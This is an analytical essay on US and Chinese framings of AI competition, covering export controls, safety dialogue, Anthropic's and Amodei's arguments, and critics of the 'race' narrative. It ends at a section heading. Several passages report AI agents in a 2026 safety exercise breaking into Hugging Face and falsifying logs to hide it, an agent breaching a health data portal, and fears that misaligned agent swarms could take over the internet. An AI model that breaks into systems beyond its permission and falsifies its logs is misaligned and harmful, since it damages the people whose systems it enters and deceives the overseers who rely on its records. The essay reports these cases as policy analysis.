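# How Western and Chinese analysts describe China's AI progress, and what this means for cooperation on AI risk

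## The terms and events behind the debate

The United States and China have the world's two most advanced artificial intelligence industries, and analysts disagree about what China is trying to do with its own. Some think it is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, before the United States does. Others think it puts most of its effort into cheap, good-enough AI for factories, hospitals and government offices. These views lead to different policy advice. If Beijing is racing for AGI, any limit Washington accepts on its own laboratories may let China take the lead, so safety agreements have to wait until each side can check on the other or the American lead is secure. If Beijing mainly wants productivity, it gives up little by agreeing to limits on the most dangerous systems, and Washington has more reason to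 propose them now.

Someone already convinced of either account can support it by quoting selectively from the same text. For example, a commentator in the South China Morning Post, writing about China's 2025 plan to spread AI through its economy, noted that it stops short of pursuing AGI, but then argued that the plan's emphasis on foundational capabilities points to ambitions well beyond immediate applications.

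### Three questions that commentary often merges

The debate involves three questions: how capable Chinese AI is, what China wants from it, and whether the relationship is zero-sum, so that whatever one country gains the other loses. These questions call for different evidence, but much writing on the subject treats an answer to one as if it also answered the others.

Analysts usually compare frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, and measure the capability gap between the best American and the best Chinese model in test scores or months. Several factors complicate this comparison. US export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to Chinese buyers, make it harder to get compute in China, meaning the chips and computing time that developers use to train and run models. A Chinese laboratory might therefore match an American model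 on a test but be unable to serve its own model to as many users. Many Chinese developers also release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so a model with lower test scores may be more widely used than one with higher scores. Developers can also get a good score through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, without being able to build the stronger model themselves.

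Test scores are little evidence of China's goals, because a country can build excellent models without trying to reach AGI first, or try for AGI with mediocre ones. The evidence about goals comes from plans, budgets and speeches, and much of it concerns diffusion, the spread of AI into ordinary use across an economy. In its AI+ Initiative, China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), called for faster adoption in virtually every industry and part of society through 2035. But companies can pursue AGI even when their government favours diffusion. Chinese statements about AGI can also be ambiguous, because the term usually translated as "artificial general intelligence" can also be read as "general-purpose AI", which might mean no more than a versatile chatbot.

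The third question requires distinguishing two ways of talking. One, *race framing*, describes AI development in the two countries as a single contest with a finish line and a winner. Donald Trump gave a clear example at a press conference on 20 November 2026, when he said "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). (SI, for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI.) The claim makes most sense if the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow lasting dominance over all rivals. Without such an advantage, it is hard to say where the finish line would be.

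*Camp framing* describes the rivalry as a contest between blocs, such as democracies against authoritarian states. It often accompanies race framing, but either can appear without the other. Trump talks of a race but also calls Xi Jinping, the Chinese leader, "my friend", as in remarks reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Conversely, an alliance of democracies could withhold chips from China for decades without supposing that anyone will ever win a race.

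Accepting that there is a race also doesn't commit anyone to seeing everything as zero-sum. When an interviewer asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent how Washington could limit military AI together with China and still win, he answered, in Frudd's account, that these were "two very different" matters. He said the United States must stay ahead, and that keeping a human involved in major military operations has nothing to do with competition. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, is more doubtful. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he argues that the United States has an advantage, but that China is still close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. To draw this conclusion about cooperation from China's capabilities, he has to assume that China wants to catch up at the frontier.

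Trade also complicates the zero-sum picture. Emmie Hine, a researcher at Yale, notes in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* that China processes about 90 percent of the world's rare earth minerals, while the American company Nvidia has 92 percent of the market for GPUs, the processors on which most AI runs. In 2025 each government gave up some of its power to hurt the other's AI industry when Washington let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China as part of a deal in which Beijing eased its limits on rare earth exports.

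### A short chronology

- July 2017: With the State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), the Chinese government set itself the goal of making the country the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030.
- October 2022: The US Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips, supercomputer components and chipmaking equipment. Its reasons, which stand in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), were weapons development, faster military decision-making and human rights abuses.
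- January 2025: DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. It set off a long argument about the size of the gap.
- July 2025: The White House published its AI Action Plan, under the title *Winning the Race*, on the 23rd. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, described its focus as American supremacy in a race with China.
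- August 2025: The State Council released the AI+ Initiative on the 26th. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025), it aims for a penetration rate of over 70 percent for AI agents and "intelligent terminals" by 2027, and over 90 percent by 2030.
- March 2026: China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets economic and technology policy up to 2030.
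- May 2026: Trump and Xi met in Beijing, where, as Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported, the two countries agreed to launch new talks on AI safety.
- September 2026: At a summit in Washington the two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts: the American one has a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", the Chinese one a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".
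- November 2026: Trump and Xi met for the third time that year, in Shenzhen on the 19th. Trump then announced "joint guardrails" on AI, for which, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), no details were available.

Restrictions and dialogue have advanced together, sometimes within the same week. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued new rules on remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected, as the Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported. The two sides also read each other's documents and act on them. When the Commerce Department announced the 2022 controls, Assistant Secretary Thea Rozman Kendler cited China's wish to become a world leader in AI by 2030, the goal of the 2017 plan. She also hinted at a contest between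 rival camps, saying that American technological leadership "is about values as well as innovation".

The September 2026 dialogue is what diplomats call Track 1, meaning talks between governments. Track 2 talks are between scholars or former officials, who can try out ideas without committing anyone. The distinction matters for judging claims about cooperation because a position shared by Chinese and American scientists binds neither government, and a government can refuse an official meeting while its academics keep talking.

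### Why some AI risks cross borders

People who want the two governments to cooperate usually have four risks in mind: loss of control, AI-enabled cyberattack, biological misuse and military miscalculation.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts in ways its developers did not intend and can no longer correct or stop. The extreme version is still a forecast. In a November 2026 essay quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control alongside a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. Milder versions have already happened. During a safety exercise earlier in 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide what they had done by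 falsifying logs. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. These breaches fall far short of a lasting loss of control, but they illustrate how the problem can cross borders, since an agent with internet access can reach a machine in another country as easily as one nearby. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that unauthorized access like this in either country would be a likely trigger for the new incident channel.

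The added danger with cyberattacks is that a government could mistake an accident for an attack and retaliate. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, distinguishes accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The two may look alike for hours or days to a hospital whose systems go down. This risk explains the interest in a hotline. The source of the danger is also disputed. Bessent told his interviewer that any AI-based attack one sees comes from Chinese models, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Australian portal ran on American ones.

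Biological misuse is the use of AI to help design or produce a dangerous pathogen or toxin. An epidemic can spread far from the country whose model helped start it, and once a developer has released a model's weights, no government can recall the copies. A country's own safeguards therefore can't fully protect it if another country's fail. The analysts VOA quoted on the incident channel discussed rogue agents, hospitals and nuclear command systems but not pathogens, although biological misuse may be the risk on which the two countries' interests differ least.

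Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, and that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone first defines which decisions humans must make. If both armies speed up, each leaves the other less time to notice an error, which could lead either side to miscalculate. This is plausible, but Liao concedes that nobody has yet worked out many concrete scenarios in which an AI mistake starts or escalates a war, so its likelihood is unknown.

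It is debatable how much of this requires cooperation. Each government can test models, secure laboratories and keep people in its own chain of command without asking the other. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) thinks the realistic first goal is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do within its own system to reduce them. With domestic measures alone, however, Beijing could not tell whether an intrusion from an American network was an accident, and Washington would have no reassurance about Chinese practices it cannot observe.

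### Who writes the analyses, and why

Governments produce much of the material that analysts use, and they write for several audiences at once. Beijing uses its plans to tell local officials and companies what it will reward, so the ambitions in them are partly instructions. An American export rule has to persuade allies and domestic industry as well as restrain China. Officials in the same government can also disagree. According to KJZZ, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent took a harder line. According to the Bloomberg report in Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November chip rule, though it was issued under the Commerce Department's name.

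State media are good evidence of what a government wants people to hear, but weaker evidence of anything else. Global Times belongs to the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper group. Its Shenzhen report covered Xi's call for AI that always remains under human control and cited a Chinese scholar who held Washington responsible for easing the chip dispute. VOA, a broadcaster funded by the US government, adopts Trump's term "SI" in its articles and explains in brackets that most people say AI, but it also quotes analysts who expect little from the talks.

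Companies know the most about their own models and have the most money at stake. An American AI developer that warns of Chinese progress strengthens the case for lighter rules at home and tighter limits on its competitors' chips. Nvidia has the opposite interest because China is a market for its products. Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, shared Lutnick's position on sales. Chinese developers gain customers and investors by looking close to the frontier. These interests are a reason to prefer measurements made by others, though the companies' claims may still be true.

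Think tanks and universities have a less direct financial stake, but many think tanks depend on governments, foundations or companies for funds. Their staff move in and out of government, so they know how policy works and sometimes have a past policy to defend. University researchers have more freedom and usually less access. Consultants such as Triolo advise businesses that want to keep operating in both countries and would benefit from calmer relations. Triolo was also one of the four people who translated the State Council's 2017 plan into English. Much of the Western debate about Beijing's intentions depends on a few such translations, including CSET's version of the AI+ Initiative, and on the choices their translators made.

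## The view that the United States must stay ahead of China

Politicians in both American parties believe that the United States must keep its lead over China in AI. Presidents Biden and Trump both built policy on this belief, although they disagreed about selling China chips. One of the fullest recent statements of this view is *2028* (2026) by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Published on 14 May, while Trump was in Beijing for his summit with Xi, it describes one future in which democracies hold a commanding lead by 2028 and another in which Chinese laboratories have nearly caught up. Anthropic competes with those laboratories and would gain from the policies it recommends, but it gives reasons that others can check.

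### The argument step by step

The argument has four steps:

1. Advanced AI may give the country that leads in it a decisive strategic advantage, or at least a large military one.
2. China is close enough to take the lead if American policy lets it.
3. A world in which the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) led in AI would be worse than one in which the United States did.
4. The United States must therefore keep its lead, which would also give it time to make AI safe.

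Anthropic's argument about strategic advantage begins with repression. Authoritarian governments have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, and AI could do that work instead. AI could also change the military balance quickly, because an army can put a new model into the field within weeks. A lead in AI might be self-reinforcing, since better models speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, and increasingly help build their successors.

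Anthropic's best example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack without human help. Anthropic gave it to selected partners in April 2026 and reports that the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the CCP could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. This is a good reason to think that a lead of a few months can matter in cyberwarfare, but not that it would bring lasting dominance. Anthropic doesn't quite claim that it would. It warns against calling the competition a race, because the word suggests that one side can win for good, and prefers to describe an ongoing contest over whose values shape AI. This keeps the camp framing and drops most of the race framing, although Anthropic still refers to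 a "race for compute" a few pages later.

By Anthropic's account, China is close behind in models despite being far behind in chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, the Chinese technology company, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, yet it puts the American lead in models at only "at least several months". It attributes this to China's talented researchers, smuggled chips, computing time rented in South-East Asian data centres, and distillation. If this is right, the size of the lead depends heavily on policy. Anthropic estimates that stopping the smuggling, renting and distillation could extend the lead to between 12 and 24 months, while letting them continue could allow China to catch up. Tarun Chhabra (2025), who worked on technology in Biden's White House before he joined Anthropic, had already told the Senate that access to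 chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor.

The evidence that a CCP lead would be worse is strongest on repression. In Xinjiang, state security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications on a scale that human officers could not have managed alone, and China has sold similar tools to other autocrats. Anthropic also argues that Chinese developers take less care. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. A US government test found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 8 percent for American models. These numbers are good evidence about misuse but much weaker evidence about which country is more likely to lose control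 of its systems, and the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face were American.

The last step in the argument, that a lead gives companies more time for safety, depends on how competition affects them. Anthropic expects that if Chinese and American laboratories are level, they will release models before testing them properly, and governments will put off regulation for fear of falling behind. Semafor summarised a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as arguing that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies yet carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. A long lead over China would relieve some of the pressure to hurry and make that care possible, but it wouldn't give any company a reason to be careful, and American companies would still be competing with one another. A two-year lead wouldn't stop OpenAI from hurrying to compete with Google.

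### From the 2021 commission to the Action Plan

Much of this argument is older than ChatGPT. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, led by former Google head Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was not ready for AI and that China's progress "should concern all Americans". The commission asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which is hostile to the race narrative but quotes its proponents at length.

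The first sweeping chip controls followed in October 2022. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticizes the thinking behind them. In its account, people who first worried that anyone might misuse advanced AI came to worry that China in particular might reach AGI first and gain unspecified advantages.

By 2024 the argument centred on AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay "Situational Awareness" that the CCP would come to recognise the importance of AGI, and wrote that the survival of the free world was at stake. He called for a trillion-dollar programme to build computing and energy capacity. In "Machines of Loving Grace", published the same year, Amodei proposed an "entente", an idea he credited to a draft from the think tank RAND. As Transformer describes it, allied democracies would scale up AI quickly while keeping key chips from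 their rivals. Authoritarian countries could then either become liberal democracies and share in the economic benefits, or face a superior military equipped with AI.

This is the most ambitious form of camp framing, because the democracies would use their lead to change how other countries are governed. It also gives Beijing an obvious reason to fear an American lead. Both essays predate DeepSeek's R1, the AI+ Initiative and the talks of 2026, so they are better evidence of what shaped American policy than of where China stands now.

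Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that R1 made chip controls "even more existentially important" than before, although it could have ended the case for them, since a Chinese company had come close to the American frontier despite them. The Trump administration was less sure about the controls. Its Action Plan of July 2025 opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, but most of its proposals concern building and selling AI, which a government could want without expecting AGI. The administration wanted to remove regulatory barriers, speed up the construction of data centres, discourage state AI laws and have the government, above all the Defense Department, buy more AI. It also wanted American companies to export their whole range of AI products.

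### Two finish lines

People who agree that America must win can mean different things by it. For many in the Biden administration, winning meant reaching AGI before China. Transformer reports that they had come to believe AGI was near and would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate for good. On those assumptions, selling China advanced chips makes little sense at any price. Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that such sales were like selling rockets to the Soviet Union during the space race (Washington Examiner, *The US-China AI war heats up*, 2026).

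David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, defined winning differently. For him, it means that the world runs on American chips, cloud services, models, applications and standards, which together make up the American technology stack. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". If they are right that AGI is not imminent, there is much less reason to cut China off, and the United States should worry more about losing customers. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. Nvidia, which has a commercial interest in selling more chips, called the export controls "misguided" and said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

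Sacks did not always define winning the same way. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* attributes to him the remark that the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". That fits a race to AGI better than a long competition for customers, which a company can enter late and still win by charging less.

The two groups largely agree about the rest of the world. Even Anthropic, which wants the strictest controls on China, wants the government to promote American AI abroad. They disagree about China itself, and much of that disagreement depends on whether selling chips to China would slow the growth of its own chip industry. Anthropic doubts that it would. Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and its main chip investment fund years before the controls began, and an executive at a large Chinese cloud company has dismissed the idea that imports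 would slow the drive for self-sufficiency. Anthropic adds that if Chinese companies can use American chips at home, Huawei has more of its own left to sell in poorer countries. That objection is strong because it applies even if AGI never comes and all that is at stake is worldwide use of American technology. It is still hypothetical, though, and nobody can observe what China's chip industry would have done without the controls.

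### Chinese open-weight models as a strategic instrument

If winning means having a country's AI used worldwide, free Chinese models may matter more than chip sales. Luong (2026) makes this case in *Two Loops*, a research paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress. Luong describes China's release of open-weight models as part of a strategy in which two feedback loops strengthen each other.

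The digital loop starts when a Chinese laboratory publishes a model's weights. Developers anywhere can adapt the model, other Chinese laboratories can build on the results, and wide use attracts talent and customers. By the end of 2025, developers had uploaded more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models to Hugging Face, the largest such family on the site. Late that year, the site's most downloaded model was a small video-captioning model that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had adapted from a Qwen model. Low prices also encourage adoption. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on one composite index of capability at a quarter of the cost.

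The physical loop involves factories, warehouses and robots. A manufacturer trains a free model further on pictures from its production line and uses it to spot defects. This produces data that no competitor can collect from the internet and that improve the next version of the model. Beijing encourages this process with subsidies for users and accounting rules that let companies record data as an asset.

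American export controls make it harder for China to train the largest models, but a small inspection model needs little computing power and can run on modest hardware in the factory. Luong concludes that if small, specialised models turn out to matter most for industry, Washington could be "targeting the wrong layer of the competition". Selling China more chips wouldn't solve this problem either.

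Luong's evidence is stronger for the digital loop than for the physical one, because anyone can count downloads and derivatives. The main example for the physical loop is an intelligent factory in Guangdong that reduced equipment repair rates by 20 percent and saved about $140,000 a year, which falls far short of showing a national advantage. Luong also reports obstacles. A co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai complained in the *People's Daily* that high-quality data in China remained scattered. In some provinces that subsidise electricity for data centres, the centres were using only 20 to 30 percent of their capacity.

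It is also unclear how much of this is strategy. Luong does not settle whether China chose openness or adapted to a shortage of chips, and companies have commercial reasons to give models away while they look for customers. If the companies' own interests are the main reason for the policy, it could change when those interests do. By May 2026 Anthropic thought that Chinese laboratories were starting to keep their best models closed, and noted that businesses were adopting Chinese open-weight models more slowly than closed frontier ones.

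### What changed in Amodei's position in 2026

During 2026 Amodei changed his mind about slowing AI development but kept most of his argument for staying ahead of China. According to Fudan University's summary, his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, still centred on a coalition of the United States and its allies that would tighten chip controls and secure democratic leadership in AI. Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly.

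He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and he had seen from the attack on Hugging Face what a swarm of badly aligned agents would do. He feared that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet. A pause had made little sense to him in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling them. Now he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

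Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes and criticises Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. If they slowed further, Amodei argues, Chinese projects could pull ahead. Those projects might lose control of their systems, but if they kept control, China could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

Amodei still wants an American lead, but he now wants to use part of it to slow down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the lead at about six or seven months, but Amodei would like a year or two. To get that much time, the United States would have to lengthen its lead first, perhaps to the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for, or China would have to slow down as well. Amodei asks for both. He urged Washington to strengthen chip controls and crack down on distillation, according to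 The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. He also set out four levels of possible coordination with China, which The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes as rising from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

This goes well beyond Anthropic's position in May, when it supported safety dialogue with Chinese experts "when possible", and is even further from the entente of 2024, in which authoritarian governments were to change or be outmatched. But the older commitments remain. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November, Amodei (2026) welcomed the planned incident hotline with China and wanted the United States to pursue coordination on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He also called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because, he argued, authoritarian states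 must not build AI first.

Trump rejected even a slowdown. Two days after the September essay, he said he wanted to keep the American lead. Kumari (2026) points out in *AI slow down* that Amodei also thinks the democracies must stay ahead. They disagree about how much of its lead the United States can safely give up by slowing down.

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei leaves out the intermediate steps of his argument. He asks what exactly China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a better model would lead to military domination when drones also need factories, minerals, energy and trained crews. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* more harshly compares the company's confidence to religious dogma. That seems unfair on chips, because Anthropic gives figures and names the ways China gets around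 the controls. The critics' doubts about military domination are reasonable, because Mythos Preview is evidence of an advantage in finding software flaws, and Amodei's argument requires much more than that.

Bauschard also sees a contradiction in fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that China could control it as a weapon. Amodei does allow that China might either lose control of AI or use it as a weapon. It is less clear why an American lead would be safe if American developers might also lose control.

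### Doubts about cooperation, and the replies

The most common fear is that China would use any American restraint to catch up. Amodei told CBS News that this was the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal. China might also gain useful knowledge from talks, and Trump has made clear that he doesn't want to share the American lead. But the experts VOA interviewed expected the two governments to exchange notices of incidents, not technology.

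Several writers answer that Chinese progress depends on American progress. ChinaTalk compares Chinese laboratories to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. They distil American models, copy methods that others have already shown to work, and train on similar data for less money. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind without these advantages. If American companies held back each new model for six months of testing, Chinese companies would start learning from it about six months later, and the gap might hardly change. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues similarly that regulation would leave Chinese companies with weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* adds that the United States has about ten times China's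 computing power.

Anthropic can't easily dismiss this reply, because Anthropic itself attributes China's closeness to distillation and American chips. The more China relies on these, the less of its lead the United States should lose by slowing down. But the reply supports delaying releases better than it supports limiting computing power. American companies would keep improving their models in private during a delay, while ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power to use up part of the lead. Chinese laboratories might also do more original research if they had less to copy, and estimates based on their past behaviour can't rule that out.

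Verification is a harder problem. The New Indian Express notes that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because nobody could detect them from a distance. Amodei takes the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles as the model for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, but satellites could count missiles. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators could help inside American companies, and Amodei himself says that governments must take the difficulty of checking compliance seriously. The United States would be unwise to rely on a Chinese promise to limit training if no outsider could check it. Agreements to report incidents require much less trust, because neither country gives up any capability by making them. And if ChinaTalk is right about the slipstream,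 the United States could regulate its own companies without any promise from Beijing.

Some in this camp also think that Chinese offers of cooperation are insincere, and that Beijing wants American laboratories to slow down but has no intention of restraining its own. Michael Rosen of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues in the Washington Examiner that China appears to be orchestrating opposition to American data centres through Senator Bernie Sanders. His evidence is that Sanders, who wants a moratorium on new data centres, invited two Chinese scholars, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, to a discussion of AI risk in April 2026. But Sanders has his own reasons to dislike data centres, and the invitation is no evidence that Beijing directs him. Treasury Secretary Bessent also attacked the event, and wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set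 the global standard. Anthropic makes a similar but more modest charge, that Chinese officials and state media call export controls futile, "likely angling to influence US policymakers", while Chinese AI executives complain of a shortage of chips. The executives' complaints are a fair reason to discount official claims about the controls.

Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook." If Beijing simply wanted Americans to slow down, its media might have welcomed the essay, so the criticism is some evidence of Beijing's sincerity. It is only weak evidence, because the essay also argued for tighter chip controls, which Beijing opposes anyway. Sincerity may also matter less than the argument about it suggests, because a government that signs an agreement for selfish reasons can keep it for the same reasons, provided the other side would notice a breach.

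Anthropic's answer to these doubts is that talks have the best prospects when the United States has a large advantage, which would give Washington leverage over Beijing. But Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He favours a deal that binds both countries, and thinks the United States must be prepared to use what he calls "the threat of throttling" to get it. Bauschard worries about what Beijing might do instead of signing. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. That is speculation too, but supporters of staying ahead have to take the possibility more seriously the more decisive they think an American lead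 would be.

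## The view that the race is overstated or misdescribed

Many researchers in the West think Washington misunderstands what China is doing with AI. Some of them argue that American companies and officials built up and spread the story of a race to AGI because it was useful to them. Others say less about motives and object that the two countries compete in several fields, with a different leader in each and no common finish line. Articles often mix the two criticisms, although they can support opposite policies. If companies and officials have exaggerated the Chinese threat, Washington would take less risk by regulating American companies and talking to Beijing. But Americans may have more to worry about than they thought if China leads in fields that Washington has neglected.

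### Who spread the story of a race to AGI

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge who studies the risks of advanced AI, contributed to much of the work that blames American companies. In a 2025 paper, "The Most Dangerous Fiction", he called the race for a decisive strategic advantage a fiction that is dangerous because acting on it could make it come true. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, quote his account of the strong version of the story, which assumes that AI can speed up AI research and that, beyond some point, the leader can keep or widen its lead indefinitely. He grants that AI could plausibly reach such a point, but disputes that the United States and China are already racing for it.

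In a 2025 article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, write that most of the Chinese government's influential advisers doubt that AGI is near. These advisers see today's methods as a promising step towards it but probably not enough. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also write that China's top leaders had not made AGI a national goal, and they found no sign of investment on the scale of the Manhattan Project. They conclude that the race to AGI is among American companies. These companies point to China when they ask for energy infrastructure, copyrighted training data and freedom from state laws.

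Transformer's spring 2026 article gives the fullest history of this lobbying. One of its earliest cases is from 2017, when Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. The New Yorker, which reported the story, quoted an official who later concluded that it was just a sales pitch. The idea persisted, but the only such project with official backers was American. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI.

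In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that the United States would fall behind Chinese competitors if it restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition. He was testifying after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users, and senators were considering regulation. Two years earlier, he had gone jogging around Tiananmen Square in what Transformer calls a publicity stunt to court the Chinese government.

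Companies that sell to the military had a simpler, financial interest in warning about China. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, he ran a full-page ad in The Washington Post telling the president that America must win "the AI War". Scale had received a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022, and Palantir, whose chief executive gave similar warnings, won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

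In 2024, lobbyists cited the race with China to oppose California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". A year later, the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race. Its chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance to surge ahead.

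OpenAI's submission to the government on Trump's AI Action Plan goes further than any of these. It mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in every policy proposal, from faster construction of data centres to looser copyright rules for training data. Some of these links are reasonable, since more data centres would help American companies compete with anyone. But because OpenAI gives the same reason for every proposal, that reason can't explain why it chose these proposals over others.

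Other researchers have found the same pattern in Congress. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, describes industry witnesses who tied the free development of AI to American values, and several senators who then repeated the connection. In *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) describe the race as central to the Trump administration's turn to deregulation. They report that the head of one technology trade group defended a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws as "important in the race against China". Both parties talk this way. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that at a hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both said that America had to beat China, while Altman asked for sensible regulation that would not slow companies down.

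Describing AI as a race can bring rewards besides lighter regulation. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that the arms-race framing brings American companies support from their own government and perhaps from others. Individuals can profit too. Soon after publishing his essay "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. Transformer reports that it now manages over $1.5 billion. His investments are some evidence that he believes the essay, but he also gains if governments act on it.

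Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which also funds the centre where the article's author is a resident journalist. The foundation works on catastrophic risks and might welcome an article that weakens a common argument against regulation. But the article also includes details that a publication serving only its funder would have left out: the foundation funds CSET and RAND, two of the institutions that the article argues shaped the Biden administration's ideas about a race to AGI, and it gave OpenAI a $30 million grant.

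The article was based on a then forthcoming academic paper, "When the Chips Are Down", which is now online as a working paper dated 28 April 2026. It had probably not appeared in a journal by October, when Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) still cited it as unpublished in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. The working paper's four authors include Ó hÉigeartaigh and Transformer's editor, so its agreement with the Transformer article and Ó hÉigeartaigh's two 2025 pieces is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent studies would be.

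### A useful story can still be true

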